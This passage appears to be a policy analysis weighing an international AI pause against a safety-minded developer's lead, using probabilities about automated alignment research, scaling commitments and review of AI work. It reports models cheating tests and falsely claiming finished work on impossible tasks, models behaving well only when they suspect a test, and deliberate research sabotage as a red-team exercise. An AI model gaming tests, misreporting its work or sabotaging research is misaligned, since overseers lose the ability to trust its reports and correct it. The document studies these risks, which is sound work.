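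1. The laboratory spends a year doing only safety research.
2. It then follows its original development path, a year late. By now it has four times as much compute, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half.
3. All the remaining compute goes to safety research until development is complete.

Under this rule, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the inferred value, they would lose only 4.1% under a milder version. Each version leaves about an 8% risk of catastrophe at the lowest productivity it allows for. Better evidence would therefore cut the loss by about two-thirds at roughly the same worst-case risk.

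### Scaling commitments as tests

Under a responsible scaling commitment, a developer tests first and then chooses whether to continue. Each test covers one model's safeguards, which is narrower than testing whether compute and labor can be converted into alignment in general, but the commitment's value depends on false passes in the same way.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways automated alignment research can fail even if no AI sabotages it. The researchers may know they have found no solution, in which case a developer that keeps its commitment will stop. Or they may wrongly believe they have found one, which is a false pass.

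False passes may be most common when alignment is hardest. Bowkis and colleagues note that models seem to misbehave more on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. If alignment can't be solved in the time available, a developer that tells its agents to solve it is giving them something like an impossible task, and an error rate measured on easier problems would be too low.

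The test also has to work for each new model. If each generation has an independent 10% chance of passing with a serious hidden flaw, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five generations will do so. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps assess the next, so if one seriously flawed model passes, another is more likely to pass too.

Success at well-measured tasks, such as those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, is weak evidence about the rest of alignment, because agents might do well at such tasks whether or not alignment is convertible. If they had a 95% chance of success when it is convertible and 80% when it isn't, their success would raise p only from 60% to 64%.

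A commitment also needs a good fallback. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the result is probably worse than an international pause. In the example, even with a perfect test, the commitment beats an immediate pause only if stopping after a failed test succeeds at least 32.5% of the time.

The same threshold applies if a pause becomes harder to arrange while the tests are running. *Radical Optionality* describes this as a general dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait. A perfect test is still worth waiting for if the delay lowers the pause's chance of success from 55% to 40%, but not if the chance falls to 30%.

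### Which choices can be undone?

When the estimates are this uncertain, it makes sense to prefer reversible choices. Suppose countries pause first and then learn for certain whether alignment is convertible. If it is, they can lift the pause and let the leading company use its lead. Overall, they succeed 64% of the time, the same as with a perfect test. A company that learns the answer only after using up its lead can't go back, so it succeeds 46% of the time. The comparison assumes the pause holds while people learn and the leader is still ahead when it ends.

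In his Forethought post, Tom Davidson proposes freezing hardware first, which fits this reasoning because a freeze is easier to lift than a stockpile of chips is to destroy. Some other steps are even harder to reverse. A company can't recall a stolen model, and people may be unable to take back control after handing it to a misaligned AI.

Waiting also does permanent harm. People who die during a pause will never benefit from whatever medicine advanced AI would have produced. A government that uses up its political support on an early, ineffective pause may be unable to arrange a better one later.

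One objection is that preferring reversible choices would nearly always favor delaying large changes, including the industrial revolution. The preference is more convincing when people expect to learn something useful while they wait. If alignment is model-bound, they may learn little during a pause, and the option to lift it later would then be worth much less.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a way to act without knowing which kind of learning matters. In its economic model, people learn about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up may do irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. A limit on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted by regulators over time, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is the only policy with that guarantee that doesn't require regulators to commit in advance. That is attractive after Anthropic's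 experience with its 2023 pledge, though the guarantee may still be weak.

In Gan's model, some ways of slowing AI development increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, requiring a laboratory to reserve fixed minimum shares of its compute for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 percentage points. A regulator therefore can't judge a rule only by how much it would slow development.

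### What to measure first

Modest evidence could change the choice. At p = 60%, the odds that alignment is convertible are 3 to 2. A result twice as likely if alignment is convertible as if it isn't would raise p to 75%, where the lead does as well as the sturdy pause. A result a little more than twice as likely if alignment isn't convertible would lower p to about 42%, where even the fragile pause does as well as the lead.

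Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of how AI is changing AI research, several of which developers could adapt to this question. One would use software to track how researchers spend their time, including how long they review AI output. Dividing review time by the number of accepted results gives the human checking time per accepted result.

Suppose 20 reviewers each have 30 hours a week. If an accepted result takes 60 hours to check, the team can accept only ten a week, however many agents it runs. If better tools cut this to six hours without letting more errors through, the limit rises to 100. That should make us more willing to rely on a safety-minded lead. If checking time stays at 60 hours or rises over several generations of models, the research looks capped by reviewers' time, which favors a pause. Checking time can also fall because reviewers are rushed, so developers should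 record how many errors reviewers miss.

Developers should also compare how much AI speeds up safety and capability research. The most reliable method Chan and colleagues suggest is a randomized experiment that compares people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. Surveys of safety and capability teams would be much cheaper, but people may misjudge how much time AI saves them. The safety and capability tasks would have to be comparable, and *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* could help with choosing them because it rates five safety and five capability research areas on seven factors that affect how much automation speeds them up.

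The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research, while the value of a pause in which researchers keep using existing AIs depends mainly on the speed-up in safety research. Suppose AI makes capability research 15 times as fast and safety research five times as fast. That would hurt a company relying on a short lead, but during such a pause researchers could do five years' worth of safety work every year. If safety research kept pace with capability research, even on work with no clear measure of success, relying on a lead would look much better. If safety research hardly sped up, both a lead and a short pause would look worse, and a much longer halt would look more reasonable.

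Blind tests with planted errors, like the exercise Bowkis and colleagues propose, would help estimate the rate of false passes. Some of the papers and safety cases should be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. If a review process misses a fraction m of serious errors, the chance that it catches all n planted ones is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

If m were 5%, reviewers would catch all 59 errors slightly less than 5% of the time. So a perfect score on 59 errors is fairly good evidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. Equally good evidence that they miss fewer than 1% would take a perfect score on about 300 errors.

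If reviewers missed half of the planted errors, safety cases would deserve little trust and a pause would look better. If they caught nearly all of them, including those hidden by stronger agents, scaling commitments and handoffs would look safer. A bad result should count for more than a good one, because planted errors may be easier to find than errors nobody expects.

Developers can partly correct for this by reexamining a random sample of real AI research some months later. Chan and colleagues suggest recording whether people found each defect during review, after review or only once the work was in use. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but serious defects still turn up in work they approved, the planted errors were too easy to find.

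Chan and colleagues also propose telling an AI to sabotage research inside a copy of the company's systems and measuring how often the company catches it. This would not show how likely the company's AIs are to attempt sabotage without being told to.

### Plans that survive a wrong assumption

A plan with many necessary steps can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely to work. A plan that depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, has a 43% chance of success. One critic counted eight conditions in a shortened list of what Google's April 2025 safety plan requires.

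It is better to have several methods, any one of which would be enough. Google's plan partly does this, since it tries both to train models to have good aims and to limit the harm they can do if the training fails. Suppose each defense fails 30% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail only 9% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance of a problem that defeats both, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If each defense still fails 30% of the time overall, both fail about 21% of the time. A second defense helps most when it would work even if the assumption behind the first were false.

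The same reasoning favors work that is useful whether or not compute and labor can be converted into alignment. Better security protects a company's lead and makes it harder for secret projects to steal models during a pause. Ways to verify what a data center is running would make a pause more durable and give a careful leader something to offer its rivals.

But a plan with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to succeed. Of the four scenarios MIRI's research agenda compares, the halt depends on the fewest conditions, on the same critic's reading, but one of them is that the world's governments agree to it. A plan that needs one condition with a 10% chance of holding is much less likely to succeed than a plan that needs five with a 90% chance each, which succeeds 59% of the time.

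### Where the example is too simple

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that a pause works equally well whether or not alignment is convertible. That assumption fits MIRI's halt better than it fits Plan A, which uses large numbers of AIs for alignment research. Suppose instead that a pause succeeds 75% of the time if alignment is convertible and 40% if it isn't. The pause then beats the lead in both cases, so there is no break-even point and testing convertibility can't change the choice. The lead is then the better choice only if the pause is fragile, or does so much harm that people would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to avoid it.

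Alignment research includes different kinds of work, so a test may show that some of it is convertible and leave the rest uncertain. A company could then use AI heavily on the parts it can check while governments prepare a pause to give people time to work on the others.

Nor does anyone get to choose freely between the two strategies. A company can decide how to use its lead, but it can only argue for an international pause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that arguing for a pause produces one. If a failed attempt leaves the lead as useful as before, the overall chance of success is

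0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 46% = 47.8%,

slightly better than the 46% from relying on the lead alone. But the attempt is worthwhile only if failure lowers the lead's chance of success by less than about two points. With a 5% chance of getting a pause, the margin is about half a point. A company that thinks a pause is unlikely can still afford to argue for one and help develop the inspections it would need, but giving up much of its lead to do so would probably be a mistake.
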